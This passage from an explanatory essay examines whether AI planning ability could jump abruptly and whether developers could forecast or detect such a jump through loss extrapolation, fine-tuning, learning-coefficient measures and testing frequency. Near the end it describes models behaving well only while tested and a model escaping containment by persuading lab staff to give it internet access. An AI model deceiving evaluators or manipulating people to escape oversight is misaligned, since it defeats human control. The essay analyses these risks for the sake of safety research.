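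In 2025, Byrnes thought that public models had this set of abilities only to a slight degree. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, but a language model that identifies a mistake in one conversation will usually start the next with the same parameters. He expected future systems to acquire all three abilities in every field, but he bet on a transition "more gradual than literally a single run", lasting perhaps a couple of years.

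This is a serious argument for a capability overhang, but the missing ability is not search. A network with Wentworth's kind of planner and no discernment could generate and compare plans in any field, but its poor judgement would limit it, just as flawed verifiers limited the systems that relied on them. It would also need a way to keep what it learned. Critics of Byrnes add that developers can already train models on selections of the models' own output, though inefficiently. If they are right, the argument for an abrupt gain must also assume a sudden, large improvement in that process.

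### Does a crude planner come first?

Even if search could raise performance everywhere, much of the gain might arrive before any network became good at searching. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues more generally in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. If many developers want a system that can plan, they will sell mediocre planners long before they have excellent ones, and each release would use up some of the overhang.

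Christiano also argues that chimpanzees' inability to do engineering doesn't show that useful intelligence appears all at once, because evolution didn't select them for usefulness. AI developers constantly test for usefulness and would notice a system that was slightly better at engineering.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees that precursors nearly always exist but denies that they must have a proportionate effect. An almost-working version of the first nuclear reactor existed about an hour before the reactor sustained a chain reaction. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but these didn't fly 80 per cent as well as the Flyer. Chimpanzees have most of the machinery of a human brain, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon.

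He also thinks Christiano draws the wrong lesson from evolution. Humans weren't selected for engineering any more than chimpanzees were, yet the brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals can design power stations. He concludes that small additions with very wide effects must exist, whatever process finds them. He grants that training by gradient descent may follow a somewhat smoother path than evolution did, since it can cover many fields with shallow skills first.

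Yudkowsky's examples show that a nearly complete system doesn't always achieve nearly complete results, but they don't show that planning has a threshold, as a chain reaction does. A network that can plan three steps ahead is useful for three-step problems, and customers will pay for it. The case for a threshold is stronger for long projects, where a planner that fails at one step in ten may finish nothing.

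Yudkowsky cites Go as a broken trend, but the case partly supports both him and Christiano. A cruder version did come first, as AlphaGo Fan preceded AlphaGo Lee and was clearly weaker. But the rating then rose by about 2,000 points in roughly two years, so anyone who had judged the method by its first version would have badly underestimated the final one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply about chimpanzees, notes that even his gradual scenario is much faster than any mainstream view. Its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast change.

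### How much of the overhang remains?

Developers have already given language models a crude version of search, through programs that compare answers and through training for reasoning. If a lack of search was holding these models back, some of the jump has already happened, when the first reasoning models produced a step up on Epoch's index. But those gains were concentrated in mathematics and programming, as the formula for flawed verifiers would predict, because answers in those fields are easy to check.

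A network that learned to search better internally would also gain less if it could already search crudely through written text. AlphaGo Zero's network, playing without its search program, would have gained up to 2,130 points from learning to do internally what the program did. With the program running, it would have gained less, because part of the new skill would have been redundant. The S-shaped returns in Hex also imply a smaller gain, since a player near the top of the curve gets little from searching further. Internal search could still be faster and better directed than search through text, so the network might gain something.

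Using most of the remaining overhang may require better judgement. Llama's results on MATH give a rough idea of the overhang's size in one field. The model could produce a right answer to 98 per cent of the problems, but voting identified the right answer to only 43 per cent, so a perfect judge would have more than doubled its score without any improvement in search. Some of those right answers were probably lucky, and training for reasoning has since closed part of the gap in newer models by making good answers more frequent. Developers have had much less to train with in fields without a program to check the answers.

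Judgement is therefore a better candidate than search for an ability that could still improve performance in many fields at once. If the ability to recognize a sound plan is general, as Byrnes believes it is in people, a model that acquired it could start using the search ability it already has. If judgement instead requires separate standards and experience in each field, the gains will come one field at a time.

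## Could developers see such a jump coming?

A jump in planning ability would be much less dangerous if developers knew about it in time. The fifth assumption is that they wouldn't, because the change would outpace their oversight. Developers could forecast the jump or notice it during training, but either would help only if they then responded before the model could do harm. Forecasting is harder because it relies on models that can't do the task yet.

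### Extrapolating a smoother measure

In 2022, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda argued on the AI Alignment Forum that sharp left turns might be visible in advance. They pointed to seven BIG-Bench tasks on which accuracy rose sharply at a certain model size. The log-likelihood of the right answer (the logarithm of the probability a model gives it) had already risen smoothly across the smaller models. Perez and Nanda suggested measuring the log-likelihood of worrying behaviour, such as seeking power, and treating a steady rise as a warning.

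Suppose a right answer is 20 tokens long, and the average log-probability per token in three successively larger models is −0.8, −0.4 and −0.2. Their chances of getting the whole answer right are e⁻¹⁶, e⁻⁸ and e⁻⁴, or about 1 in 9 million, 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 55. On a test of 100 such questions, the first two models would probably score zero and the third would get about two right. If the average halves again in a fourth model, to −0.1, that model's chance will be 14 per cent. If it shrinks by only a quarter, to −0.15, the chance will be 5 per cent.

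Critics asked which point on a smooth line marks the coming jump. As the example shows, that depends on the answer's length, how it is scored and whether the trend continues. Perez and Nanda clarified that they hoped to predict whether a behaviour would appear, rather than when. Another critic noted that they had shown smooth lines only for tasks that later jumped. If tasks that never improved had equally smooth lines, the lines wouldn't help predict which tasks will jump. A defender proposed a fair test, in which someone who hasn't seen the large models' results tries to predict them from the small models' results.

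A rising log-likelihood can also mean that a model is getting better at writing coherent text of every kind. If the probability of a deceptive answer rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 while that of an honest one rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, both have risen a hundredfold and the model is no more inclined to deceive than before. In one of Wei and colleagues' graphs, the probabilities of right and wrong answers rose together until training used a little over 10²² arithmetic operations, then separated.

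For search, the biggest difficulty is choosing what to measure, because many different plans can reach the same goal, whereas a sum has one right answer. One commenter asked which log-likelihood developers could measure to foresee that a model could hack the firmware of a graphics processor. The choice of prompt matters too. On a logic task called Web of Lies, Google's PaLM models scored no better than chance at every size when given the standard prompt. When the prompt had them write out their reasoning, accuracy climbed smoothly with size from about 45 to 100 per cent, which a forecast based on the standard prompt would have missed.

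### Fine-tuning a smaller model

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models, training them further on examples of one task, and found that this let weaker models perform above chance. With more examples, even weaker models could do so. They could therefore measure this threshold at several amounts of fine-tuning and estimate where it would be with none.

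They describe a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, A is how quickly the score rises and E is the loss at which it starts to rise. The threshold E depends on the number of examples, D:

E = k(log D)^α + C.

The constants k, α and C come from fitting the results. Suppose the score starts to rise at a loss of 2.2 with 10,000 examples, 2.1 with 1,000 and 2.0 with 100. If the pattern continues down to ten examples, few enough to put in a prompt, the ordinary model's score would start to rise at a loss of 1.9.

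Snell and colleagues fitted this formula to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

| Task | Extra training compute between the forecast and the ability |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
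| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (common-sense questions) | 1.9 times |

One GSM8K forecast failed even though an earlier one had succeeded. The larger models already existed, so both forecasts were tests on known results. To forecast an unknown result, Snell and colleagues used LLaMA 2, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of the difficult programming problems in the APPS set. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion), but had no model of that size to check. By comparison, they note that OpenAI predicted scores across a thousandfold increase in compute on tasks where models had already begun to improve.

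The method may work less well for search than for exam questions. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only brings out an ability it already has. In the second case, the method could detect a capability overhang but would miss a planner that hadn't formed yet. Snell and colleagues also expect fine-tuning to help less when a model must combine many skills. In the star-graph experiments, fine-tuned models either nearly mastered a search problem or did little better than guessing, so failed fine-tuning is weak evidence that a larger model will fail too.

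Developers could still use fine-tuning to look for a broad overhang. They could train an early checkpoint on examples of checking and backtracking, as Gandhi and colleagues did with Llama, and then test it in fields the examples didn't cover. If its scores rose in most of those fields, they could expect a planner that formed later in training to have broad effects.

### Watching for changes inside the network

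Developers are more likely to notice a jump if they measure a specific ability than if they track only the overall loss, which hides most abrupt changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, which shows how much the extra context improves the model's predictions. This difference changed abruptly as induction heads formed, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. A method called POLCA groups training examples whose losses fall at the same time, so researchers don't have to name the skill in advance.

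Measures of a network's internal workings can give an earlier warning, but most, like Nanda's progress measures, depend on knowing the algorithm in advance. A measure designed to detect A* could miss a planner that joins partial routes together.

The local learning coefficient doesn't require a theory of the algorithm. It estimates how precisely a network's parameters must be set to keep the loss low. Consider all the settings close to the current one whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume of these settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

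ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. This leaves out a factor that changes more slowly. For a network with two parameters, x and y, simple losses give these values:

| Loss near its minimum | λ | Fall in volume when ε goes from 0.01 to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 100-fold |
| x² (y has no effect) | 1/2 | 10-fold |
| x⁴ (y has no effect) | 1/4 | 3.2-fold |

A low coefficient means many small changes to the parameters hardly matter. Replacing memorized routes with a compact planner might therefore lower the coefficient.

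Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of parameters. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead estimates the coefficient by making small random changes to a checkpoint's parameters, favouring changes that keep the loss low. The less the loss rises on average, the lower the estimate.

The measure comes from singular learning theory, which offers a reason to expect abrupt changes. In Bayesian inference, which weighs every parameter setting by how well it explains the data, the favoured solution is roughly the one with the lowest

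nL + λ ln n,

where n is the number of examples and L the average loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and a coefficient of 50. The simple one wins until there are about 43,000 examples, and then the complicated one takes over. Gradient descent isn't Bayesian inference, however, and Hoogland and colleagues say that the connection between the two remains to be understood.

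They tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and divided its training into stages at the points where the curve briefly levelled off. The first four stages matched changes they could identify.

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common short phrases and began to use each token's position |
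| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to record the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model made better use of earlier text |

The researchers found no significant change to explain the fifth stage. A second network, with about 50,000 parameters, also went through five stages as it learned to fit lines to data, and four of those stages matched identifiable changes.

The heads that would later become induction heads began to work together in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's output or attention patterns. But Hoogland and colleagues could recognize this as groundwork only because they knew which heads to examine.

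Developers also can't predict what the next stage will bring from a curve that levels off between stages. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to stand out. Because the coefficient is calculated from the training loss, a planner that improved few of the model's predictions might hardly affect it. Newer versions of the coefficient cover one part of a network or one kind of text, and developers could perhaps restrict them to planning problems. According to Barez and colleagues, these versions need a lot of computation and have worked only on toy models so far.

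*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the basic coefficient for much larger networks, across training checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with higher coefficients were generally harder to compress, as the theory predicts. This is a useful check because nobody knows the true values for large transformers. But DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model behind R1-Zero, is almost a hundred times larger than the largest of these. The computation required could also be a problem. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports using 40 high-end processors at once to compute a related measure, which uses similar random sampling, for a Pythia model with only 1.4 billion parameters.

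Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes can give early warning is retrospective. Researchers study a finished model, work out what to look for, and then find it in earlier checkpoints. Nobody has yet used the local learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened.

### How often would developers have to test?

Some changes begin and end between two saved checkpoints. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) places an early internal transition in Pythia-1.4B between steps 256 and 512 of a 143,000-step run, and the model's developers saved no checkpoint between those steps. The model processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), so the gap covers more than 500 million tokens but less than 0.2 per cent of the run. The transition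 could have taken all 256 steps or only a few.

Other transitions give a rough idea of the speeds involved. If each took the same share of a 100-day run as it did in its original experiment, they would last this long:

| Transition | Duration in a 100-day run |
|---|---|
| Competition between routes in the Sokoban network | About 11 hours |
| Continuing a repeated sequence in a Pythia model | Under 17 hours |
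| The drop in BERT's loss as it learned grammar | 2 to 3 days |

These durations may not hold for larger models, and they depend on how long the original researchers chose to train. Exam scores for Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model rose over many checkpoints, which would give developers more time.

Suppose a developer tests its model each time the training compute has quadrupled, and the 100-day run uses the same amount of compute every day. If the last test is on day 100, the previous one is on day 25, so a jump on day 26 would go unnoticed for 74 days. Forecasting could cover some of this gap. A forecast made on day 25 would extend past the end of the run with the 4.3-fold lead that Snell and colleagues achieved on exam questions, but only to about day 48 with the 1.9-fold lead they achieved on common-sense questions.

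Daily tests would probably miss the middle of an 11-hour transition, but they would find the result within a day. That may be soon enough for a model that is only learning to predict text and has no access to other systems. A model that uses software tools during reinforcement learning can already act on its surroundings, so even a day could be too long. The tests also have to be sensitive enough to detect a planner that is still weak or that heuristics usually override. Developers would need evidence from inside the network to catch a planner that behaved well only because it was being tested.

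### Responding before the model does harm

Barez and colleagues propose a procedure for acting on such evidence. Developers would choose a quantity to monitor and decide in advance what range is acceptable and what they will do if the model leaves it. If it does, they would intervene, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and continuing with different training data, and then test the model again. Barez and colleagues found no published system that carries out the whole procedure at scale, though researchers have tried parts of it. One group removed text related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, and the models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge.

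Planning is harder to remove than a body of knowledge, because stories, proofs and recipes all contain examples of it. Developers also want models that can plan. A more realistic response might be to stop training, restrict the model's access to other systems and study what has changed. Researchers could restart training several times from a checkpoint saved before the jump, with the training examples in a different order each time. If the jump came at about the same point in every run, they could study it repeatedly and estimate roughly when to expect it in the next model. Barez and colleagues cite work in which abilities usually appeared at similar stages in different runs, although a few runs differed substantially.

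Adam Jermyn argued in 2022, in another post on the AI Alignment Forum, that how much time developers have to respond also depends on how capable the model is when it jumps. If the first sharp left turn happens in a weak model, researchers can watch its alignment fail, try remedies and learn from their mistakes. If it happens only after aligned models have become better than people at alignment research, those models can help solve the problem. Jermyn thinks the most dangerous case lies between these, when a model can do serious harm but can't yet help much with the research.

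He acknowledges that a model could be dangerous without being a strong researcher. For example, it might carry out a plan using published information about pathogens. Developers might therefore face a dangerous sharp left turn well before they had superhuman help with alignment.

One commenter thought that researchers could safely study even a human-level system in a simulation, provided it had never learned about computers, laboratories or the internet. Jermyn doubted that developers would train such a system. He expected them to use huge text collections with plenty about programming and manipulating people. He guessed that containment would fail when the model persuaded someone in the laboratory to give it internet access.

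Jermyn also suggested putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment to fail, so that researchers could study a sharp left turn while it was still harmless. Researchers could properly test early-warning methods the same way. One team could train small models on tasks where search sometimes appears abruptly, while another tried to predict each jump using only earlier checkpoints. A good record on small models wouldn't guarantee success on large ones, but it would be the first evidence that these methods can predict a jump before it happens.
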